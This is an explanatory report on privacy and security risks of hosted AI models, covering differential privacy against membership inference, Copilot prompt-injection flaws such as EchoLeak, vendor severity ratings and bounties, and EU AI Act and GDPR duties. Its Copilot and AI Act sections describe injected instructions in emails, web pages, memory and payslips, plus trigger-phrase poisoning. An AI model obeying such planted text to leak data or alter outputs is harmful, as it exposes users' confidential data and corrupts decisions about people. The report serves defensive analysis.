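Withholding scores and rewording questions work only against attacks that depend on the scores or the original wording. Differential privacy limits every attack that relies on the model's answers, including future ones, because it limits how much a single training record can influence the model.

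Consider two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record. A training procedure M involves some randomness, so each dataset could produce many different models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record makes no difference at all, and the model can't learn anything from it. The number δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

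The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models about which the attacker would say "yes, this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of a yes is the attack's true positive rate. If it was not, the probability of a yes is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With δ close to zero and a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker can find at most e × 1%, or 2.7%, of the members at ε = 1. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981, so the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which is meaningless because no attacker can find more than 100% of the members. The exchanged version of the definition gives a slightly better limit of 99.97%, which still allows an attacker to find nearly all of them.

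| ε | Most members an attacker can find at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These are worst-case upper bounds, not predictions. A model trained at ε = 8 may resist every known attack, but the evidence for its safety then comes almost entirely from testing rather than from the formula. A customer told that a model is "differentially private" should therefore ask for ε first.

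The formula also gives a minimum ε for a model from an attack's results. If an attack finds 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, as the window-based attack did, and δ is negligible, the training procedure must have had an ε of at least ln 14.6, or about 2.7. Any smaller value advertised for a model with that result is wrong.

The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the hospital's data contain ten letters about the same patient and each letter counts separately, a guarantee of ε = 1 per letter weakens to ε = 10 for the patient. To guarantee ε = 1 per patient, the hospital would have to group the letters by patient before training.

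Differential privacy also does not stop a model from learning facts about people in general. If a certain combination of symptoms usually indicates alcohol dependence in the hospital's data, the model can apply that pattern to the worker whether or not their record was included. Shokri and colleagues make the same distinction, because no useful model could avoid such conclusions.

### Private training and its cost

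The usual method changes a few steps of ordinary training:

1. The software picks a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates the gradient, the change to the weights that would most reduce the model's error on that record.
3. It scales down any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, so that an unusual record cannot pull the model further than a typical one.
4. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
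5. It changes the weights by the noisy result and updates a running total of ε.

In symbols, with learning rate η, batch size B and noise level σ, the new weights are

w − (η / B) × [Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise of standard deviation σC].

Adding more noise lowers ε, and training for more rounds raises it. Scaling down gradients limits what the model can learn from rare cases, which may be the important ones in a hospital. The noise hides some of the real pattern, especially in small datasets, which have fewer records to average it out. Calculating a separate gradient for every record also takes more memory and time.

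Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested defences on image classifiers trained on 2,500 pictures. Only differentially private training and very strong regularisation consistently reduced membership inference, including attacks on unusual records, which are easier targets. But private training matched the accuracy of an unprotected model only when ε rose above 100, where the privacy guarantee is meaningless.

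Applying differential privacy only to the second stage of training, after the model had already learned from other, non-private pictures, worked much better. It reduced leakage with minimal loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning a language model is similar, because the model has already learned English in pretraining and has less to learn from the hospital's records in the private stage. However, the experiment used small image models, so the hospital can't assume that its own loss of accuracy would be as small.

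*Pop Quiz Attack* also reports an average AUC of 0.708 for a defence based on differential privacy, the lowest of the three defences it tests. This is weak evidence about private fine-tuning, because the paper uses a private method to generate synthetic examples, many of them near-gibberish, and does not fine-tune the target models with the procedure above.

### Who can apply it

Only the model developer can make pretraining private, because nobody else controls the data or the training run. A customer can't add the privacy guarantee by filtering answers or changing the system prompt. In 2025, Google showed that private pretraining is possible by training VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model with public weights, at an ε of at most 2. The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, not whole documents or people, and Google described the model's abilities as comparable to those of models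 trained without such a guarantee about five years earlier. A developer competing to sell the most capable model has little reason to accept that loss of capability.

On a managed service, the customer chooses the fine-tuning data, but the cloud provider's software does the training. In 2025, Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI let customers choose ordinary training settings, such as the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, but not ε. The hospital should check the current settings for the model it wants. Encryption, private networks and a promise not to share the training data are useful, but they don't limit what people can learn about that data by querying the finished model.

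AWS Clean Rooms and Google's BigQuery can apply differential privacy to database queries. They add noise to the statistics an analyst calculates, which protects the privacy of the people in the database. This has no effect on a model that the same customer fine-tunes.

A customer that needs a guarantee can rent machines from any of the three companies and fine-tune a model with public weights there. Free software for private training includes Opacus, which Meta developed, and libraries from Google. The customer then needs an expert to choose C and σ, group the records by person and track ε. The customer also becomes responsible for securing the model. Bedrock can import and host some models tuned elsewhere, so the hospital could train privately on rented machines and still use a managed interface afterwards.

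| Stage | Who can make it private | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model developer | Choose another model |
| Fine-tuning on a managed service | The cloud provider, by offering the setting | Use the setting if it exists; otherwise leave sensitive records out |
| Fine-tuning on rented machines | The customer | Run private training itself |

For many applications, the simplest defense is to avoid training on private records. A hospital could keep patient letters in a database and let the application fetch only those the signed-in doctor may read. The model's weights then contain nothing about the patients, and the hospital can delete a letter when data protection law requires it, without retraining the model. Fine-tuning makes more sense for teaching a model a format or style, and invented letters may be good enough for that.

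If the hospital must fine-tune on real records, it can measure the leak before opening the model to others. It should set aside a random part of the records, fine-tune on the rest with as few passes as the task allows, and then run attacks such as Pop Quiz on both parts. The random split avoids the flaw in the Wikipedia tests. Measuring low false positive rates takes a fair number of records, since 1% of 1,000 non-members is only ten people. A good result shows that these attacks failed. It doesn't guarantee that others will fail, but testing is still much better than not testing.

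### Why prompt filters do not address this attack

Membership inference queries contain no injected instructions or harmful requests for Prompt Shields, Bedrock Guardrails or Model Armor to detect. An employer's query about a worker looks like a doctor's query about a patient. Asking for the next word of a sentence is a normal use of a language model, and a multiple-choice question about a film could come from a student.

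Output filters also have little to detect in these attacks. Removing personal data from answers helps if a model recites its training records, but the answer to a multiple-choice question may be only the letter B, and a classifier under attack returns a normal label. The attacker already has the personal data and learns whether it was used in training only by comparing answers.

A cloud provider might notice the sampling attacks because they send hundreds of requests that differ by a word, much like the series of near-identical images that some detectors look for. But legitimate autocomplete tools send similar series. Pop Quiz would be even harder to detect because it needs only four questions per person.

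## Microsoft 365 Copilot: which flaws the cloud provider repairs

Customers of a finished AI product depend on the cloud provider to repair its flaws. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. Researchers have found several prompt injection flaws in Copilot that would have let outsiders steal data. Microsoft repaired these flaws on its own servers, but it makes no similar commitment to repair flaws that only let attackers change what Copilot tells its user.

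### EchoLeak

Suppose a lawyer at a firm that uses Copilot is working on a confidential merger. When the lawyer asks about it, Copilot searches the emails, documents and chats the lawyer is allowed to open and adds relevant passages to the prompt. These passages can include text from a stranger's email.

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that such an email could make Copilot leak data. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that the attacker needed no account at the victim's organisation. The lawyer only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, and didn't have to click on anything. Copilot could then put confidential details into its answer in a form that sent them to the attacker automatically. Anything Copilot could read on the lawyer's behalf was at risk.

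Microsoft had three relevant protections in place:

- a classifier that looked for injected instructions in outside text
- a filter that removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers
- browser rules that limited where the Copilot window could load content from.

The attack got past all three. The last two were fixed rules, but both had gaps.

Microsoft catalogued the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and rated it critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for security flaws. Its score in the US government's vulnerability database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), although both records list the attack as needing no privileges and no action by the user.

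Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, deployed the full fix in May and announced the flaw on 11 June. It told Fortune (2025) that customers did not need to do anything and that it was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that the patches also introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts. Turning on such an option would make a firm safer, but Copilot would miss whatever the firm's clients had written.

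There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft is the main source for this, since it runs the service. The law firm could not have looked for an attack itself before June because it did not know the flaw existed.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration" from a production AI system. That claim is debatable because the only known leaks took place in controlled research. The researcher who reported a similar flaw in Bing Chat also writes, in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, that Microsoft had already fixed that flaw in 2023.

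### How long repairs took

In August 2026, Microsoft patched a flaw in Copilot Personal, the free consumer version. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes how one click on a malicious link could expose a user's chat history and data from connected email, calendar and file services. A web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them. Varonis saw no evidence that attackers had used either method.

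The flaw scored 8.8 and did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to United Nations University. The law firm could still have been exposed if a lawyer had connected a personal Copilot account to a mailbox containing client messages.

Two other cases allow a rough comparison. Embrace The Red gives a detailed timeline for a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research.

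| Flaw | Product | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 2 months |
| Copirate 365 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months |

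Four cases are too few to show which company is faster. CoSnitch combined three weaknesses, and Microsoft had already made a partial fix in February, according to Fame Systems, a German IT company. In the Copirate case, Microsoft reproduced the problem within four weeks and paid the researcher a reward in December, but did not start rolling out the repair until 25 February. Customers therefore remained exposed for more than three months after Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

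A clear advantage of hosting is that once a repair is ready, every customer gets it without installing anything. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, from January 2026, as belonging to an "exclusively hosted service". That flaw also scored 9.3, and the entry records no exploitation.

Customers have few ways to check afterwards whether someone attacked them. In ShadowLeak, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's network monitoring might have shown nothing. According to Microsoft documentation from April 2026, quoted by Embrace The Red, changes to Copilot's memory create no entries in the customer's audit log. A law firm that suspected tampering would have to ask each lawyer to look through their saved memories.

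### How Microsoft rates AI flaws

Microsoft publishes the criteria its security team uses to rate reported flaws. The rating matters to customers because Microsoft says it always prioritises repairs for critical and important flaws. As of June 2026, Microsoft rated the main types of AI flaw as follows:

| Flaw | Consequence or data involved | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or adversarial input | Exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions for that user, without a click | Critical |
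| Prompt injection or adversarial input | The same, but the user has to click or do something similar | Important |
| Prompt injection or adversarial input | Only changes the model's output | None; a content issue |
| Theft of a model through its answers | Confidential model | Critical |
| Reconstruction of training records, or inference of a person's sensitive attributes from them | Confidential training data | Important |
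| Extraction of another user's inputs | Confidential inputs | Important |
| Membership inference | Confidential training data | Moderate |
| Membership inference | General or public training data | Low |
| Extraction of the system prompt | Any | Not a vulnerability |

EchoLeak belongs in the first row of the table. SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is harder to place. It could have exposed emails and files after one click, which would normally be rated important. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated it critical in June 2026. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes that rating to Varonis and says Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5, or medium, because the attack requires a click. Microsoft describes its criteria as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so customers may not be able to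 predict every rating from the table.

The same rules apply to adversarial inputs as to prompt injection. The online marketplace's altered photo of a pistol would probably get no severity rating, because it doesn't expose anyone's data or perform a privileged action for another user. An altered image that made an assistant send out someone's files could be rated critical.

Microsoft rates membership inference as moderate at most, however sensitive the data are. It counts an inference only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient" level of confidence, which it does not define. Microsoft gives the inference of sensitive attributes the higher rating of important, but membership can itself be a sensitive attribute, as it is for a worker whose record is in an addiction clinic's data.

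Excluding system prompts is more reasonable, since customers should not keep secrets in them anyway.

Microsoft has changed these criteria since introducing them. The original announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, listed prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability. It also had a category for tampering with a model during training, which is no longer in the table. The most important change is that the June 2026 table doesn't distinguish between manipulated answers that only the attacker sees and those that reach other users or influence decisions about them. Microsoft originally excluded the first kind and promised a higher severity for the second.

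Microsoft now decides only whether a content issue is in scope for investigation. It considers how detailed the answer is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. Its listed categories include hate speech, self-harm and help with weapons. The category closest to a false business answer is "information integrity", which covers content meant to deceive or manipulate "public understanding". A false statement to one lawyer does not obviously fit, although Microsoft says the list is not exhaustive.

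### The same flaw in a custom application

Microsoft's division of an AI system into platform, application and usage layers also determines who has to repair a flaw. According to Microsoft, each layer needs its own protection:

- The platform layer needs a safety system that filters harmful instructions on the way in and harmful content on the way out.
- The application layer needs a second safety system to inspect the material added to the prompt and the traffic with plugins and data sources.
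- The usage layer needs access controls, secure devices, monitoring, rules on acceptable use and staff training.

In Copilot, Microsoft is responsible for the first two layers, including the plugins. For a model interface, Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* makes the customer responsible for the application's safety systems and plugin configuration.

Suppose a second law firm builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model in Microsoft Foundry, connects it to the lawyers' mailboxes, and makes the same mistakes that led to EchoLeak. A stranger's email could then make either firm's assistant leak the details of a merger.

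| Weakness | Who repairs it in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Who repairs it in the firm's own assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The filter does not recognise the injected instruction | Microsoft | Microsoft improves the filter; the firm has to turn it on and tag the emails |
| The model follows the instruction | Microsoft, with the model developer | Microsoft or the model developer; the firm can only change its prompt or switch models |
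| The assistant mixes strangers' emails with confidential files | Microsoft | The firm |
| An answer can send data to an outside address | Microsoft | The firm |
| The lawyer can open files that they don't need | The firm | The firm |

After one report from Aim Security, Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot for every customer. Outside researchers are unlikely to examine the second firm's private assistant, so the firm has to find the flaw itself. Even if Microsoft improved its filter after EchoLeak, the second firm's assistant could still send data to outside addresses until the firm's developers closed that route.

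But the second firm can act faster once it knows about the problem. Its developers could disconnect the mailboxes or block outside addresses the same afternoon, while the first firm would have to wait for Microsoft or stop using Copilot. This is also why Amazon's policy of leaving defense against prompt injection to the customer is easier to defend for custom applications than it would be for a finished product.

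Copilot Studio lets people build agents without writing code. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test agent from which a simple prompt injection obtained credit card data and a free trip. Microsoft runs nearly all the software behind such an agent, but its 2026 reward programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded flaws caused by a user-created agent's insecure design. A secretary who builds an agent to sort client emails may not realise that they are responsible for designing it securely.

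The last row of the table describes the part of the problem that both firms can control. Copilot uses only the files that a user already has permission to open, but many firms have old shared folders that are open to everyone.

### What reward programmes accept

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI pay outside researchers who report certain flaws. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, covers the consumer versions of Copilot and pays $100 to $30,000. Microsoft pays $8,000 for a complete report of a critical prompt injection or adversarial input, which it classes as "inference manipulation". If the flaw also counts as ordinary information disclosure, the award rises to $12,000. A moderate membership inference flaw is worth $1,000.

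The programme excludes content issues, attempts to extract the system prompt, and injections that affect only the attacker. Researchers have to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even if they find them through Copilot. This makes sense for repairing the model, but Copilot customers still depend on Microsoft to pass the improvement on.

Microsoft ran a separate programme for the business product only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, for participants in a hacking event. It paid nothing for moderate flaws, including membership inference. Researchers could also earn rewards outside those dates. The Copirate researcher received one in December 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software* reports that Microsoft has extended rewards to serious flaws affecting its cloud services generally.

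Google started a dedicated bug bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. Some prompt injections qualify, although SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives the examples of an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's emails to the attacker. Google's basic award for its most important products is up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

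Google, much like Microsoft, looks at the consequence of an injection. A filter's failure to catch an attack does not qualify by itself, as Shah learned after reporting the Model Armor results.

OpenAI runs a safety bug bounty programme alongside its security one. The safety programme accepts problems that create a real risk of harm even if they are not conventional security vulnerabilities, including cases where a third party's text reliably hijacks a user's agent. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report submitted to the wrong programme can still reach the right team.

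| What the researcher reports | Microsoft (Copilot) | Google | OpenAI (safety programme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text makes the assistant leak a user's data | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| An outsider's text makes the assistant take a harmful action | Accepted if the action is privileged and affects another user | Accepted | Accepted for agents |
| A user jailbreaks the model in their own session | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, with occasional private programmes for particular harms |

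ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* is the source for OpenAI's position on jailbreaks.

### Attacks that only change an answer

Suppose a stranger's email makes Copilot tell the first firm's lawyer that a court deadline is a week later than it is. No data leave the firm, and Copilot takes no action. The attack has no severity rating under Microsoft's criteria, but it could make the firm lose the case.

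The firm has few ways to protect itself. It can't retrain the model or add a filter inside Copilot. Microsoft expects customers to have people review Copilot's outputs, but the false date would look like any other date. A lawyer who checked every answer against the original documents would save little time by using Copilot.

It makes sense to treat content issues separately, because language models make mistakes without any attacker, and a security team that rated every wrong or offensive answer would have less time for flaws like EchoLeak. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, so their impact on anyone else is hard to judge. Google also told SecurityWeek that a reward programme is the wrong format for content issues, though it still wants researchers to report them.

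The boundary also partly reflects what engineers can reliably repair. They can close a route by which data leave a product and test whether it is closed, but they have no comparable way to guarantee that a model will ignore a false statement in an email. For this reason, Embrace The Red argues that the outgoing connection is the only part of such an attack where a company can realistically enforce a limit.

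Microsoft may also act on a flaw that has no severity rating. It found more than 50 prompts that 31 companies had hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make AI assistants favour their products. Some of the prompts included instructions to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft says it has added protections against such prompts to Copilot and continues to add more.

However, this example also supports the objection. EchoLeak has no known victims, while ordinary businesses in 14 industries have already tried to manipulate assistants' answers. Attacks without a severity rating may therefore be more common than rated ones, even if each does less damage. Microsoft has also not published a commitment about how soon it will deal with unrated attacks.

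Rejected reports are weaker evidence against the boundary. Microsoft dismissed four reports about Copilot from the engineer John Russell, according to TecnetOne. One concerned exposure of the system prompt, which Microsoft openly excludes. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an injection flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that Microsoft owns. Microsoft did not consider the flaw a security issue because it expected a setting called Workspace Trust to prevent it. That decision is easier to defend than one about a false answer in Copilot, since the customer at least has a setting to use.

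The current criteria treat a user who jailbreaks a model the same as the lawyer who reads a false deadline, even though only the user knows that the answer was manipulated and the lawyer has no practical way to find out. Microsoft's original criteria accounted for this difference by giving more weight to answers shown to other users. If Microsoft restored that rule, it would not have to rate every hallucination, because a researcher would still have to show that an outsider had deliberately and reliably changed someone else's answer.

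Until then, the law firm should not rely on Copilot's answers alone for decisions that are hard to reverse. It could require lawyers to check court dates and payment details against the original document, and exclude strangers' emails from Copilot's searches if there is an option to do so. If a lawyer finds a manipulated answer, the firm can report it through Microsoft's researcher portal as "AI derived harm", Microsoft's category for content issues.

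## The EU AI Act: who must make a system built on a hosted model robust

The European Union's AI Act requires the "provider" of a high-risk AI system to make it resistant to attacks. If a bank builds a credit-scoring system on a hosted model, the provider is the bank, not the cloud company, even though the bank cannot inspect the model's weights. The requirement will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

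### Who the provider is

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The bank is therefore a provider even if only its own loan officers use the system. It is also a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

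Under the Act, a hosted model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The company that trained a large language model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" and has different duties. A cloud provider that only hosts the model is one of the bank's suppliers.

A customer that buys a finished system can also become its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out when this happens:

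| What the bank does | Who is the provider of the scoring system |
|---|---|
| Builds it on a hosted model | The bank |
| Buys a finished scoring system and uses it as intended | The seller |
| Puts its own name on the purchased system | The bank, though a contract can allocate the duties differently |
| Substantially modifies the purchased system | The bank |
| Turns a general-purpose assistant into a scoring system | The bank |

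A bank could end up in the last row by accident. If its loan officers start pasting applications into an AI office assistant and asking it to score them, the bank has arguably changed the assistant's purpose and taken on a provider's duties.

In the last three cases, the original provider has to help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made clear in July 2026 that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant has good reason to put that prohibition in its terms. A bank that ignored it would take on all of a provider's duties without being entitled to the original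 provider's help.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, they must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

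- poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws.

The list does not mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems to cover it. Suppose a loan applicant hides an instruction in their payslip for the bank's model to treat their income as secure. If the model follows the instruction, the applicant has altered the system's output. A lawyer could object that the applicant is not an unauthorised third party, because the bank asked them to upload the payslip. The better reading is probably that the bank authorised only the payslip, not an instruction to its model. No authority can have settled the point for credit scoring, because Article 15 does not yet apply to it.

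This duty covers attacks that cloud providers may not commit to fixing. Microsoft, for example, gives no severity rating to an injection that only changes a model's answer. In credit scoring, that answer is what matters, and the bank has to protect it whether or not its supplier considers the weakness a security flaw.

Membership inference fits the article less well because it does not alter a system's output. It can fall only under "confidentiality attacks", which the Act does not define.

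Article 15 also has a separate rule on errors and faults that happen without an attacker. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) describes how machine learning research similarly distinguishes natural robustness, which often concerns changes in the data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation. The data might change, for example, when a recession makes applicants' finances look different from those in the training records. A system can do well on one kind of robustness and badly on the other, so the bank needs to test both. Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity and hope that technical standards will bring the legal terms closer to the research.

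A provider that follows a "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. They have published one, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The bank therefore has no official limit on how many injected instructions its system may obey, and has to choose and defend its own.

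The bank will probably also be able to assess its own scoring system. Under the Digital Omnibus, only biometric uses on the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as remote face recognition, currently need outside assessment bodies. Self-assessment saves the bank money, but it means that nobody independent has to look for weaknesses before the first applicant gets a score.

The Omnibus also confirms that a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. That law concerns products with digital elements, so this helps a company that sells scoring software more than a bank that builds a system for itself.

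### What applies now

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities were not ready. For uses such as credit assessment, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
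| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 15 and 25 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 15 and 25 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

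The Act does not currently require the bank to make its scoring system resist attacks, or require the bank's suppliers to help. Other laws, including data protection law, already apply.

If the bank puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly. A bank could launch in November 2027 and operate for years without having to comply with Article 15, which gives banks an incentive to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

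With a hosted model, however, the bank may not be able to keep the design unchanged, because cloud providers retire old models and the bank then has to move to a new one. If a new model counts as a significant change, which seems likely for a system that consists largely of the model, the provider's retirement schedule will determine when the bank's grace period ends.

### What model developers must do

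Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), they must document technical information about their models. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists two sets of documentation, one for companies that build systems on the model. That set covers matters such as the model's architecture, acceptable uses and the type and origin of its training data, but it does not have to include the results of attack tests.

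The Act places further duties on developers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale through the companies using the model. These developers must test their models with attacks, reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*).

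This last duty is of limited help to the bank because it protects the model itself, for instance against theft of the weights. A developer could secure its data centres perfectly and still supply a model that follows an instruction in a payslip. The attack tests are more relevant, but they are meant to find systemic risks, which do not include a wrongly approved loan.

Different authorities may also supervise the two companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. A national authority will normally supervise a bank that builds on another company's model. That authority can demand evidence from the bank, but the model developer, which the AI Office supervises, may hold the evidence.

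### What the bank must show

The bank's system reads an applicant's payslips, bank statements and written explanation, and returns a score. As its provider, the bank has to:

- check that the system meets the Act's requirements before first use, and sign a declaration of conformity
- state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use
- keep the technical documentation for ten years
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
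- correct, withdraw or disable the system immediately if it does not comply
- prove compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request.

A bank that complies with the internal control rules in financial law is treated as having most of the quality management system that the Act requires. It must still set up risk management, monitoring after launch and the reporting of serious incidents under the Act itself.

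Because the bank has a duty to keep logs, it needs to decide about logging early. If the bank does not turn on logging in its own account, it may be unable to reconstruct why an applicant got a particular score.

Much of the remaining evidence is available only from suppliers:

| Question | What the bank can find out itself | What it has to ask its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate are the scores? | Error rates on old loan applications | When the model will change |
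| Does the system resist manipulated documents? | Results of attack tests on the finished system | Whether the developer trained the model against such inputs, and how it did against attackers who had the weights |
| Does the prompt filter catch injected instructions? | Detection and false positive rates on the bank's own documents | What each update to the filter changed |
| Can an attacker find out who was in the training data? | Results of attacks on its own fine-tuning records | Whose data the developer used, and how it protected them |
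| Could someone have poisoned the training data? | How it checked its own records | How the developer checked the rest |

The measures in the middle column are enough for the bank to make a reasonable case on prompt injection. It can restrict the model to extracting figures from the documents and use ordinary software to calculate the score. A hidden instruction could still make the model report a false income, but the bank could compare that figure with the salary payments in the applicant's account. The bank controls these measures and can document them without the cloud provider's help.

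The case is much weaker for poisoning. A model might behave normally until its input contains a particular phrase that an attacker planted in its training data. The bank is unlikely to find that phrase by testing, so it has to rely on what the model developer tells it.

### Whether the model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous information. If people can recover personal data from a model, the model itself may contain personal data, and the companies that run and use it would then need a legal basis for doing so.

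Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, when a model counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that authorities must decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are insignificant for every person in the data:

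- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, intentionally or not.

Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost and the time they take. The EDPB says membership inference may be possible "in realistic scenarios" and lists it among the attacks a company could test for.

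Suppose the bank fine-tunes the model on the files of 5,000 customers who defaulted on a loan. Anyone who can tell that a person's file was in the training data knows that the person defaulted. Attacks such as Pop Quiz are too cheap for cost to deter many attackers. If such an attack worked reliably on the bank's model, the bank could hardly call the model anonymous.

Hosting only partly helps the bank's case. The EDPB accepts that an internal model that only employees can query may need less testing than a public one. However, authorities should also consider what someone with direct access to the model could extract. Filtering answers or hiding confidence scores does not protect against someone who obtains the weights.

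The opinion puts particular weight on privacy-preserving training methods such as differential privacy, which the bank can use only if its fine-tuning service offers them. According to the opinion, good test results are evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The documentation should ideally record who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

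A bank that uses somebody else's model also has to assess whether the developer trained it lawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement, and be more thorough when the risks to the people in the data are greater. Under the AI Act, the bank's own declaration of conformity will include a statement that its system complies with data protection law, but the EDPB does not regard that as conclusive.

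If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can impose a fine, require retraining or, where proportionate, order the developer to erase the model. Erasure would stop the bank's scoring system from working, even though the unlawful training happened before the bank signed its contract.

Credit scores also raise an issue under the GDPR, which the opinion mentions but does not analyse. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on it. The GDPR restricts such decisions and gives people rights against them. So the bank can't treat a manipulated score as a mere suggestion if its loan officers nearly always follow the scores.

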